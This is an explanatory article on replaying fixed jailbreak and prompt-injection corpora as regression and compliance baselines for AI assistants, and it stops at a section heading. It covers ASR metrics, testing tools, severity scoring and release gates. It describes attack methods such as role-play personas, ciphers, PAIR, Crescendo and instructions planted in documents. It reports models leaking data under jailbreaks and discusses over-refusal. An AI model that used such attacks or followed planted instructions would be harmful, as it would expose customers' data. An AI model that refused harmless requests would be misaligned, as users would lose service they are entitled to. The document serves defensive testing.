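# Fixed jailbreak corpora as regression and compliance baselines

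## What a fixed jailbreak corpus is and what it is used for

A fixed jailbreak corpus is a stored set of known attack prompts that stays the same from one test to the next. Testers replay it to check whether safeguards that held before a change to the AI system still hold after it, and organisations keep the results as a record of testing.

For example, a company may have to replace the language model behind its customer assistant because the outside supplier is retiring it. Before the switch, the company sends the same 500 stored attacks to the old and new versions of the assistant, keeps everything else constant, and scores all 1,000 answers by the same rule. If the old version fails on 15 prompts and the new one on 40, the failure rate on these 500 prompts has risen from 3% to 8%. The company can also list the prompts on which only the new version fails. It learns nothing directly about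 attacks outside the 500.

*Jailbreaker* (Gupta, 2026) describes much the same routine for a customer-support bot. Gupta, who works at the security firm SpecterOps, built a tool that runs one dataset of unsafe requests before and after a team rewrites the assistant's instructions, changes what it may retrieve or adds a filter. Much of the difficulty he reports is bookkeeping, such as testers forgetting which prompt produced which answer or rerunning an attack after accidentally changing the configuration. Because he is writing about his own product, the article is evidence of how practitioners work but not of how well the method performs. The tool is meant to make comparisons repeatable, and Gupta says it does not determine whether a model is "secure".

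### Terms

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should prevent. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's user. Some use role-play to assign the model a persona at odds with its rules. Others use ciphers or less common languages that the model can read but that its safety training did not cover. Others append strings found by a search algorithm.

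Prompt injection is text, often inside a document or web page, that makes an AI application follow an attacker's instructions. It works because an application combines material from several sources into one input. That input includes the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the operator gives the model before any user input, and may also include the user's question and documents the application has fetched. In NIST's usage, prompt injection and jailbreaks overlap, since an attacker can inject a jailbreak that overrides the system prompt.

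A corpus that mixes jailbreaks and prompt injections needs a different standard of a safe answer for each. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that in a jailbreak the user is the adversary and refusal is often the right response. When the attack sits in a retrieved document, the user is honest, and the assistant should ignore the planted instruction and still finish the job. An assistant that refused to summarise any document would resist every such injection but be useless. He and colleagues therefore separately measure whether the assistant completes the user's task under attack.

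A guardrail is a filter or classifier outside the model that screens inputs or outputs. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes testing such filters on their own and then testing filter and model together, end to end. If an input filter stops a stored prompt in the end-to-end test, the prompt never reaches the model, so the safe outcome does not show how the model would have responded.

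The judge is the rule, model or person that decides whether an attack attempt succeeded. In garak, an open-source testing tool that *garak* (2024) introduces, "probes" send the prompts and "detectors" act as judges of the responses. The judge's decisions give the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = attempts scored as successful ÷ all attempts

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the choice of denominator matters when prompts are repeated. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), which compares models with and without explicit reasoning, used garak to send 35 stored probes to each model three times, for a total of 105 attempts per model. A probe that succeeds once in three tries adds 1/105 to the ASR but 1/35 to the share of probes that ever succeeded. Either figure is legitimate, but a comparison between two versions has to use the same one for both.

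### Fixed prompts and attacks that change

A prompt is "fixed" if its author finished it before the run, without reference to how the system under test would answer. He et al. define a static attacker as one who writes the attack before the target starts work and does not query the target. An adaptive attacker tries an attack on the deployed system, watches what happens and revises it.

Freshly generated attacks fall between the two. A language model can write a new batch of test prompts for every run, an approach that *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces to work from 2022. The prompts are new to the target but not necessarily tailored to it. Changing the prompts makes results harder to compare between runs. If the company in the example had used a new batch for each version, a rise from 3% to 8% could have come from a weaker assistant or a stronger batch.

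Adaptive methods do more than replay saved prompts. In PAIR, one model proposes a jailbreak and refines it using the target's reply. Crescendo spreads the attack over several turns, beginning with seemingly harmless ones. NIST describes automated attacks of this general kind as involving an attacker, a target and a judge. A replay has only a target and a judge because its prompts are already written. It therefore takes few resources, but it doesn't try another wording if the target has learned to block the saved one.

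The prompts in a fixed corpus may come from an adaptive attack. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) used one stored PAIR jailbreak for each of the 200 harmful behaviours in HarmBench, a public benchmark. Some of these prompts failed even against undefended models, so the researchers generated replacements until they had working attacks for more than 90% of the behaviours used in training. They then kept the pool fixed while the defended models changed.

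A company's corpus can have the same problem without anyone noticing. Some of the 485 prompts that failed against the old assistant may never have worked on any version of it, with or without safeguards. Such a prompt can still reveal a regression if it works on the new version, but its failure is very weak evidence that the safeguards have any effect.

Public benchmarks are also fixed corpora. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) observes that standard sets such as JailbreakBench rely on static prompts and implicitly assume an adversary who does not adapt. In its own experiments, an optimiser starts from the benchmark prompts and searches for more damaging ones. A stored collection can thus be replayed unchanged or used as the starting point for a search, but the test is no longer a replay once the tester starts modifying prompts in response to the answers.

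### Regression, compliance and discovery

The company may want three different things from its 500 prompts. It may want to check whether anything has got worse since last time (regression). It may have to show a customer, an auditor or a regulator that it tested the assistant (compliance). And it may want to find attacks on the assistant that nobody at the company has thought of (discovery).

A fixed corpus suits regression testing because the prompts only have to be the same on both sides of the comparison, with some able to produce a failure. They need not be a fair sample of real attacks, or even especially strong ones. Zhou proposes a "frozen regression suite" of high-value cases and previously observed failures, which runs automatically whenever the model version, the prompt templates, the retrieval ranking or a large part of the underlying documents changes. The suite checks for broken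 constraints, such as a weakened refusal, and allows the wording of the answer to vary. Zhou illustrates the design with an assistant in clinical research software but does not measure how many regressions it would catch.

Blocking known attacks is also useful in itself. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, notes in *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that low-skill users can apply a single static attack string to many queries. Developers cannot patch copies of an open-weight model after release, but a company that hosts its own assistant can block a known attack and replay it after each later change to check whether the block still works. FAR.AI has also proposed a common minimum for developers' safeguards, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the ranking of four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*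 (2026).

A fixed corpus can provide part of the evidence for compliance. It can produce a dated record of which prompts went to which version, what came back and how the judge scored it, and another person can repeat the test. Zhou argues that suites of this kind serve as evidence that a team has tested and mitigated "known high risk behaviors", which excludes risks nobody has identified yet. The record shows that the company ran a defined test on a defined system, but not that those 500 prompts were the right test for a product that handles, for example, refunds in six languages. Someone has to argue for that separately, whether or not a law requires the company to test.

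In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six cases of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, and found no standard for what to report. In half of the cases, the organisation published no specific examples of the harmful behaviour it had found. They conclude that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater". A fixed corpus addresses part of this problem because its scope is explicit and others can reproduce the run. But it is also easier to game, because a team that knows the 500 prompts can tune the assistant until it passes all of them.

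Replaying a fixed jailbreak corpus cannot uncover new attacks, because every prompt in it records an attack that somebody has already found. It can still reveal that an old attack works on a new model, which the company may not have known.

He et al. compared fixed and adaptive prompt injection attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B, with no defence and with each of seven defences. They took the most successful attack in each setting, and the average attack success rate (ASR) was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Part of this gap may come from case selection, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones, to limit cost, ran on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable. On a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These results are credible evidence that adaptive attacks succeed more often, but they don't show how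 large the gap would be for a commercial assistant.

Open-ended testing can also miss risks. Feffer and colleagues report that some testers working under time pressure kept returning to the same risk area because harmful output was easy to obtain there. Results from two such exercises a year apart would be hard to compare. Zhou proposes letting testers explore freely, then turning a selection of their successful attacks into repeatable test cases.

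Using one corpus for all three purposes can also create bad incentives. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier security researchers who insisted that red-teaming "is not an audit", because treating it as one may make people less willing to share information about vulnerabilities. Similarly, if a corpus's pass rate goes straight to an auditor, the staff who maintain it could have less reason to add prompts that the assistant fails.

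### Two precedents from software

For decades, software engineers have rerun old tests after a change. When they fix a defect, they keep the test that reproduced it and run it on later versions to catch the defect if it returns. *SWE-191* in NASA's software handbook requires project managers to plan and conduct regression testing to show that changes have introduced neither defects nor a security vulnerability. NASA also lists the test results and execution logs as evidence of compliance. The same suite therefore serves both regression testing and compliance, and a fixed jailbreak corpus is used in the same two ways.

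The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1 definition of regression testing, which imbus' *regression testing* reproduces in a glossary, covers changes to a tested item "or to its operational environment". So if the supplier updates the model behind the customer assistant, the company has a reason to retest even though its own code hasn't changed. Under the standard, whether a set of regression tests is sufficient depends on the item and the change, so no list of 500 prompts can be adequate for every item and change.

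The analogy is weaker in other respects. Under NASA's guidance, engineers trace which parts of a program a change affects and choose their tests accordingly. A company that swaps one model for another has no comparable way to tell which prompts the change affects, so it is prudent to rerun them all. A pass is also weaker evidence than in ordinary software, where a repair usually removes the fault that the test exposed. A jailbreak prompt may stop working only because a defence now detects its wording. He et al. show examples in which a rephrased injection keeps the attacker's goal and gets past a defence that relies on such surface features.

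The second precedent is the distinction between a vulnerability scan and a penetration test, which NIST sets out in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008). A vulnerability scanner compares a system's features and responses with a database of known weaknesses. It is fast and largely automatic, and it can check compliance with a security policy. But it needs frequent database updates, raises many false alarms, misses real flaws, and cannot detect weaknesses that appear only when an attacker combines several steps. NIST warns that a scanner may rate each of several flaws as low-risk and leave the assessor "falsely confident" about the system as a whole.

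In a penetration test, people imitate real attackers and look for combinations of weaknesses that lead further into the system. The work is slow, needs expertise and can damage the system under test. A corpus replay is more like the scan. Similarly, garak's designers modelled it on Nmap, which maps a network by sending packets and analysing the replies. NIST treats scan results as one source of targets for a penetration test, and the company can use its replay in the same way. If most of the 40 successful prompts are role-play attacks, those are a sensible place for human testers to start.

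## How a baseline run works

In a baseline run, the company with the customer assistant selects and freezes its prompts, fixes the settings, sends the prompts, scores the answers, compares the scores with the baseline and decides whether to release the change. The first run has no earlier result to compare with, so its scores become the baseline.

### Selecting the prompts

Public attack sets are the easiest to obtain. FAR.AI reports in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and ran 1,500 combinations of them against each of four leading models. It called an attack universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area such as cybersecurity. It found 448 universal attacks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that fails FAR.AI's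 minimum standard is open to techniques that anyone can look up. FAR.AI treats the standard as a floor, so a model that meets it may still be insecure.

Public attacks can play the same role in the company's corpus by showing whether a new model is weak against well-known methods. But they weren't written for this assistant, so few of them will test whether it gives away another customer's address. A public set can also be lopsided. If 300 of the 500 attacks are variants of one role-play, the ASR mostly measures resistance to that role-play. MLCommons (2026), an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, lists balanced coverage of attack types among the priorities for its jailbreak benchmark. The company can limit the number of prompts of each type and report results for each type separately.

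An organisation can also use its own confirmed failures, which may come from its testers, outside consultants, automated scans or incidents with real customers. *LLM red teaming* (2026), a guide from Braintrust, which sells testing software, advises saving the attack exactly as the tester submitted it, including spacing, encoding, earlier turns of the conversation and any documents or tool responses that contributed. The team also saves the unsafe answer and writes down what a safe one would be. Braintrust offers no measurements of how well this works, but the reasoning is sound. Each of these attacks has worked on the organisation's assistant at least once, while many public prompts may never have, so a later pass is better evidence that a defence is working.

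The corpus needs harmless requests as well as attacks because an assistant that refuses everything has a perfect ASR of 0 out of 500, even though no customer can use it. The share of harmless requests that a system refuses is its over-refusal rate. If the company adds 250 harmless requests to the corpus, this assistant refuses all of them, so its over-refusal rate is 100%.

These control requests have to closely resemble the forbidden ones. Nearly any assistant will answer a question about delivery times, so such questions reveal little. A better control is a customer's request to change the address on her own account, which shares most of its vocabulary with an attempt to change someone else's. *Fortress*, a benchmark from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, pairs each of its more than 1,010 expert-written attack prompts with a harmless counterpart, and its ranking shows each model's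 over-refusal score beside its risk score. Readers can use the two scores to see whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones or just refuses a lot.

Guardrails let developers adjust the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" in the classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, meaning the harmless and low-risk requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted more false alarms in return. If the customer-assistant company widened the margin of its own filter and replayed only the attacks, it would see the improvement in blocking them but not the additional false alarms.

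The controls also need their own scoring rule, because refusing an attack is a pass but refusing a harmless request is a failure. Braintrust recommends keeping the two sets separate for this reason.

### Freezing the prompts and fixing the settings

To freeze the corpus, the company saves the final text of every prompt, gives the collection a version number and records its hash, a short string computed from the collection's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, so two runs with the same hash almost certainly used the same prompts. A version number alone is weaker evidence because a colleague may correct a typo without updating it. Such a correction could affect the results, since some attacks depend on odd spelling.

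MLCommons wants attacks to be written as code that other people can run to regenerate the prompts, which helps in checking where a prompt came from. For a replay, however, sending the saved text is safer, because a later version of the code may produce something slightly different. If the file for a multi-turn attack contains only the user's messages, a later message may refer to something that wasn't in the new model's replies.

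A later run is comparable only if the company also knows how it configured the earlier one.

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Corpus version and hash | Someone adds, removes or edits prompts, and the failure rate moves although the assistant is the same. |
| Exact model identifier | The supplier's general product name now points to a newer model, and the company compares two models without knowing it. |
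| Full system prompt | An editor deletes the sentence that blocked an attack, and the team blames the model. |
| Guardrail version and threshold | A stricter filter hides a weaker model, or a looser filter makes an unchanged model look worse. |
| Sampling temperature | Answers vary more or less than before, and rare failures become more or less frequent. |
| Attempts per prompt | Extra attempts give a rare failure more chances to appear. |
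| Judge version and instructions | A stricter judge fails answers that the earlier one passed. |

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words. The company should test at the live assistant's temperature. A temperature of zero gives more consistent answers, but it may hide failures that customers would encounter.

The number of attempts per prompt can greatly change the result. Suppose an attack works one time in ten, and the company counts a prompt as failed if any attempt succeeds. The chance of a failure rises from 10% with one attempt to about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) with five independent attempts. A company that moved from one attempt to five without recording the change would see more failures from an unchanged assistant.

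Some settings are outside the company's control. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may change over time in response to feedback, and a customer of a hosted service may never see a version number. Without one, the company should at least record the date and time of the run. If the old version is still available, rerunning it on the same day as the new one is better than relying on a result from several months ago. For an assistant that retrieves documents or uses tools, the company should also save a copy of the documents and a list of the assistant's permissions.

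### When to run the suite

Zhou proposes a frozen regression suite that contains factual, privacy and bias tests as well as jailbreak prompts. It runs after changes to the model or its provider, the prompt templates, the retrieval ranking or the main documents. Zhou doesn't include guardrail changes in this list, but does suggest testing the guardrail's code whenever developers change it. Testing the filter alone doesn't show how the complete assistant behaves with a new threshold, so a jailbreak corpus should run after guardrail changes too. Braintrust adds changes to tool permissions and software dependencies, and recommends scheduled runs because a hosted model can change without any action by the customer.

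Zhou suggests matching the amount of testing to the size of the change. A new provider might require the full suite and fresh red-teaming, while a minor prompt edit might need only part of the suite. Running only part carries some risk, since a short edit to the system prompt can remove an instruction meant to stop an attack. Braintrust's compromise is to run a sample during development and the full set before the change goes live. A full run of the 750-prompt corpus should usually be affordable.

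### Sending the prompts

The prompts should go to the complete assistant, with its system prompt, tools and guardrails in place. The developers of Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, recommend this because some failures, such as leaking data through a tool, appear only when the tools are present. The tools should operate on test accounts so that a successful attack can't issue a real refund.

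Zhou recommends planting invented names, addresses and record numbers in the test data. If an invented address turns up in an answer where it doesn't belong, a plain text search will find it, and no real customer has lost any privacy.

It also helps to send each harmful request once without the jailbreak, which Gupta's tool can do. If the assistant also complies with this plain request, the jailbreak technique isn't the cause of the failure, and a filter trained to recognise that technique won't fix it.

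Open-source scanners such as garak automate much of the work, but their defaults don't always suit a fixed corpus. By default, garak generates five answers per prompt, sets no random seed and uses a placeholder system prompt. A tester who runs it against the bare model with that placeholder isn't testing the company's own instructions. A team can set the seed, number of answers and scoring threshold on garak's command line, or load a configuration file, so it can save its choices and repeat them. It should also keep the same version of garak, because an update can change the bundled prompts.

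Promptfoo, another testing tool, generates attacks from a description of the application. According to Promptfoo's *Getting started*, its main command creates several hundred attacks, saves them in a file and runs them. This command also updates the attacks to match the latest configuration, so editing the configuration can produce new attacks. To replay a fixed corpus, the company has to keep the file and use a separate command that runs the saved attacks without generating new ones.

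A scanner's log also helps identify incomplete attempts. garak's *Reporting* describes log files that distinguish between attempts that never reached the target, attempts with an answer but no score, and attempts with both. A prompt that timed out should not count as one that received a safe answer. The company should resend it or leave it out of both sides of the comparison.

### Scoring and comparing

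An exact rule is the best way to detect a failure that has a recognisable sign, such as a planted address. It takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same answer, but it can miss a leak that the assistant has reformatted or paraphrased. For such cases, Braintrust recommends using a language model with written criteria, after the team has checked the model's decisions against human labels.

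In an example from garak's documentation, a keyword detector passes 17 of 20 answers, a failure rate of 15%. Because garak can apply several detectors to the same answers, a failure rate means little without the name of the detector that produced it. The company should also keep the raw answers so that it can rescore both versions if it later changes the judge.

It then compares the versions prompt by prompt. A rise from 15 failures to 40 could mean that the new version introduced 25 failures and fixed none, or that it fixed five and introduced 30. Engineers need the list of new failures, which the totals don't provide. Two versions can even have the same failure rate but fail on entirely different prompts.

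A comparison with the previous version also shows only the direction of change. FAR.AI notes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that laboratories usually describe their safeguards by comparing them with those of earlier versions. An assistant may improve on a very weak predecessor and still be weak, so the company has to look at the failure rate itself as well as the change.

### Severity levels

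A release gate has to treat a leaked address differently from a rude reply, which means that each case needs a severity level. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports, assessors give a jailbreak zero to three points on each of four factors:

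- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools and models already allow.
- **Capability scope:** how many kinds of cyberattack it helps with.
- **Ease of deployment:** how little skill and human effort it takes to use.
- **Ease of discovery:** how easily an attacker can find the technique.

The points combine into a rating from low to critical, with capability gain carrying the most weight.

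This framework cannot supply the levels for the customer assistant because it covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, not disclosed addresses or unauthorised refunds. The Forum is also collecting comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it in the meantime.

A company whose corpus does consist of cyberattack prompts could borrow the four factors, with some care. Any attack from a public set is easy to discover, so that factor won't help rank the public prompts. A larger difficulty is that the Forum measures capability gain against the tools that exist at the time. Anthropic's earlier draft of a similar scale gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would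 rate zero today, even though the model's behaviour is the same, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

Updating severity labels over time makes sense for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first. In a replay, however, it could turn a critical case into a trivial one between two runs and loosen the gate without anyone deciding to. The company should therefore freeze the severity labels along with the prompts and, if it revises the labels, apply the new ones to both versions being compared.

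Another candidate comes from 0DIN, which runs a reward programme for people who report AI vulnerabilities. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.30 × *R* + 0.30 × *F*)

*V* is the share of vendors whose models the tactic affects, *M* the share of models it affects, *R* the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt it, and *F* the average fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, a tactic that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, can be adapted to two of three subjects, and has 80% fidelity scores 6.95 out of 10. The score mainly reflects how widely a tactic works. It could help the company choose public prompts, but it doesn't measure how a successful attack would affect its customers.

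Microsoft's advice fits the company's needs better. According to Business Standard, Microsoft thinks the severity of an incident depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access or an automated action, rather than on the jailbreak technique alone. The same result can therefore matter much more in one application than in another. For example, Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing them, but a retailer whose system prompt contains confidential discount rules would want to keep it secret.

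### Release gates

Zhou argues that organisations should decide in advance which results block a release, which require further review and which count as an incident. The framework leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds. Braintrust suggests blocking any change that causes a regression on a safety-critical case, and having the security and product teams agree on limits for less severe categories.

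For the customer assistant, the limits and results might look like this:

| Category | Prompts | Old version | New version | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical: personal data, unauthorised refunds | 80 | 0 failures | 1 failure | None | Blocked |
| Serious: help with fraud or other harm | 170 | 3 failures | 5 failures (2.9%) | 3% | Passes |
| Minor: abusive or off-topic text | 250 | 12 failures | 34 failures (13.6%) | 15% | Passes |
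| Harmless requests | 250 | 5 refusals | 12 refusals (4.8%) | 5% | Passes |

The single critical failure stops the release. A gate based only on the overall failure rate would count it as one of 40. Promptfoo's *Command line* describes a built-in gate that signals an error if any test fails or if the pass rate falls below a chosen threshold. To apply the limits in the table, the company would have to run each category separately or write its own rule.

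The minor category passes even though its failures have nearly tripled. The company could also limit the increase per release, for example to five percentage points, with some allowance for random variation. The minor category's rise of 8.8 points would then block the release too. The fixed limit of 15% would still be needed, because each release sets the baseline for the next. Without it, three successive rises of four points would each pass, taking the minor failure rate from 4.8% to 16.8%.

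Zero tolerance is also hard to apply. Braintrust describes a typical report in which testers find 12 successful attacks, engineers fix eight, and managers accept the remaining risks. If the remaining four attacks enter the corpus as critical cases, a rule against any critical failure will block every release. A rule against only new failures would let releases continue, but everyone could forget about the four. The company could instead keep a short list of accepted failures, each with an owner and an expiry date, and block the release for any other critical failure.

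### One case from prompt to decision

The critical failure in the table could have the following record. The case is invented, and a placeholder stands in for the attack.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | 0117, corpus version 3, hash on file |
| Source | Failure that an in-house tester confirmed; engineers then added an instruction to the system prompt |
| Attack text | [ATTACK TEXT: role-play request for another customer's address] |
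| Test data | An invented customer with an invented address |
| Safe behaviour | The assistant withholds the address, however the request is worded |
| Severity | Critical: discloses personal data |
| Settings | Same system prompt, guardrail and temperature for both versions; one attempt each |
| Judge | Text search for the address, then a model judge for paraphrases |
| Old version | Address withheld: safe |
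| New version | Address disclosed: unsafe |
| Decision | Release blocked |

The company sends the saved prompt to both versions. The old version refuses, but the new one accepts the role and gives the street and house number, which the text search finds. Case 0117 goes on the list of regressions, and the gate blocks the release because it allows no critical failures.

With one attempt per version, the old assistant may have passed by chance. Repeating the prompt on both versions would help establish whether the new one is really worse. The gate decision doesn't have to wait for those results, because the new version has already disclosed an address.

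The engineers might strengthen the instruction in the system prompt or add a filter for addresses. They should then replay all 750 prompts, since either change could affect other cases. They should check the harmless counterpart of case 0117 especially closely, because a customer who asks which address her own parcel is going to should still get an answer.

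## Replaying the corpus after a model, system prompt or guardrail change

The customer assistant consists of a model, a system prompt and a guardrail, each of which the company can change separately. A replay tests all three together, so it helps to change one part at a time. This isn't always possible, since a new model often needs a rewritten system prompt. The company can then also run the new model with the old system prompt. Suppose the old assistant fails on 15 prompts, this intermediate version on 45 and the final version on 20. Comparing only the old and final versions would show five extra failures. The intermediate run also shows that the new model fails much more often with the old system prompt and that the new prompt offsets most of the increase, so a careless edit to the new prompt could bring many failures back.

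### Replacing the model

A new model has different safety training from its predecessor and often new abilities. It may stay in a role longer or read a cipher the old model couldn't, and either could make an old jailbreak work again.

Developers test for this themselves and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model. For example, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, compares o3 and o4-mini with the older o1 on two sets of known jailbreaks. The scores are the share of answers that didn't break OpenAI's policies. On jailbreaks from human red-teamers, o1 scored 0.97, o3 1.00 and o4-mini 0.99. On StrongReject, an academic benchmark, o1 and o3 both scored 0.97 and o4-mini 0.96. OpenAI concluded that the new models were roughly on par with o1. This is useful as a regression test, but o1 already scored 0.97 on both sets, which left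 little room to measure improvement.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) tracks how several generations of models handle known prompt injections. One set of injections hides instructions in data from connected services. Another uses stronger attacks and targets web search and function calls.

| Known prompt injections | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
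| Connected services | 0.649 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Search and function calls | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.697 | no score | 0.910 |

Higher scores are better. The easier set cannot distinguish GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would still show whether a later model performed worse. OpenAI has since retired both sets because they were saturated.

OpenAI assembled a new fixed set of jailbreaks covering biology, violence and cybersecurity for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Attacker models wrote the prompts, with instructions to break earlier GPT models. Astra refused more often than GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that the older models should be expected to score lower because the attacks were designed to defeat models like them.

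A company's corpus can have the same bias. Suppose testers collect 100 attacks that all work on the old model, and 30 of them also work on the new one. The ASR falls from 100% to 30%, even if the new model is no safer overall, because nobody has searched for attacks that work on the new model. A collection of repaired failures has the opposite bias. The old assistant passes every case in it, so the new one can only do equally well or worse. It is good for detecting regressions but can't show that an upgrade has made the assistant safer.

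Stored single prompts can also misrank two models' resistance to an attacker who keeps trying. *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report by Conley and Chang (2026), tested 15 commercial models with 2,006 fixed single prompts each and with multi-turn attacks that could adapt to the model's answers. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of the single prompts and 24.68% of the multi-turn attacks, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed on about 34% and 7.89%. A company that moved from GPT-5.4 to Nova 2 Lite would see its failure rate rise twelvefold on stored prompts but fall by two thirds on multi-turn attacks. The report tested the models without system prompts or content filters, so a finished product might behave differently. But the gap is large enough that a company choosing between suppliers shouldn't rely on single prompts alone.

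Replaying a fixed corpus also misses attacks that aren't in it. GPT-5 responded more safely than o3 to malicious prompts in OpenAI's benchmark comparisons, but several groups of researchers reported jailbreaking it after its release in August 2025 (SC Media, *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*).

### A baseline that moves

A system card's scores for an older model may differ from those published at that model's launch. In the o3 and o4-mini card, OpenAI notes that the values for "live models" such as o1 come from their latest versions and may vary slightly from the launch values. The GPT-5 card includes the same caveat for o3. By the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI also warned that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare its current tables with scores from older cards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*,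 complains that changes in method have made many of the measurements incompatible with earlier cards.

Whether a new model's refusal rate counts as an improvement can depend on which version of the previous model is the baseline. If a model refuses 95% of a fixed set at launch and 91% after a year of updates, a successor that refuses 93% is two points better than the version customers use today but two points worse than the one they originally approved. A customer deciding whether to switch needs the comparison with today's version. But if every system card compares a new model only with the current version of the last one, a slow decline between releases may never appear in any table.

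The company with the customer assistant can avoid this by keeping its original result and also rerunning the old version next to the new one:

new today − old at baseline = (new today − old today) + (old today − old at baseline)

If the ASR was 3% at the baseline and is now 5% for the old version and 8% for the new one, the swap accounts for three points of the five-point rise. The other two arose before the swap and could come from a change to the old model, a change to the judge or chance. Rescoring the saved answers with today's judge would show whether the judge is responsible. The company has to rerun the old version before the supplier switches off the old model.

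### Silent updates, settings and fine-tuning

A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. Suppliers sometimes disclose this. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In other cases, customers find out only when something stops working.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) treat model updates as a software supply problem and propose that the application's owner should control when to accept them. The owner first writes a "production contract" that states what the model has to do. The owner then groups tests by the kind of damage a failure would cause and holds back the update if any group misses its threshold. In their example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of the database tests must pass, all structured output must have the right format, and no security violations are allowed.

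Chishti and colleagues tried this on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, through Anthropic's web interface. They wrote 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output, ran each one three to five times, and checked the answers partly by running the code and partly by hand. Database and authentication code remained stable across models, but tasks that required JSON often broke. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed list-processing tasks, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. They conclude that an overall correctness score would have hidden these regressions. Because they give examples rather than failure rates, the trial is better evidence that the procedure is workable than of how often it would find regressions.

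The study also describes what may have been a silent update. A database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 one day and failed a safe-encoding test the next, while Sonnet 4.5 was stable on both days. This is weak evidence, as the study largely acknowledges. Some identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another, and the web interface showed no exact version, so the change could have been chance. None of the 25 prompts was a jailbreak, so the study doesn't measure how often safeguards drift.

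An Anthropic post-mortem that Chishti and colleagues cite is better evidence that hosted models change without notice. It describes three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, including routing errors on up to 16% of requests. The bugs made answers worse, and there is no suggestion that they weakened safeguards, but a safety fault of the same kind would be hard to detect. Suppose 16% of the company's 500 prompts, or 80, went to faulty servers, and the failure rate on those 80 rose from 3% to 9%. The replay would show about 20 failures instead of 15, a difference that could easily be random. Frequent scheduled replays would help, because a small rise that persists for several weeks is harder to dismiss.

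A change of settings can have as large an effect as a change of model. Many models have an optional reasoning mode that works through a problem before answering. When Conley and Chang turned it on for Grok 4.1 Fast, the multi-turn ASR fell from 88.30% to 43.47%, and the single-prompt ASR fell from 34.15% to 23.98%. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports the opposite effect for the smaller model Qwen3-8B, which gave safe answers to 75.6% of jailbreak prompts without its thinking mode and 52.0% with it. Because reasoning can make a model more or less safe, a company that turns it on should replay the whole corpus.

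Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a company's own examples. It alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so training on polite conversations about refunds can also change how the model responds to a jailbreak. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) includes fine-tuned weights among the changes after which developers have to repeat a safety evaluation. The company can usually still run the original model alongside the new one.

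The corpus must stay out of the training data, or the model may learn to refuse the 500 stored attacks and little else. OpenAI checked for a similar problem with Astra by having an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data write half of the prompts in each static test. Good results on those prompts are better evidence that Astra's defences extend beyond the attacks it trained on.

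### Editing the system prompt

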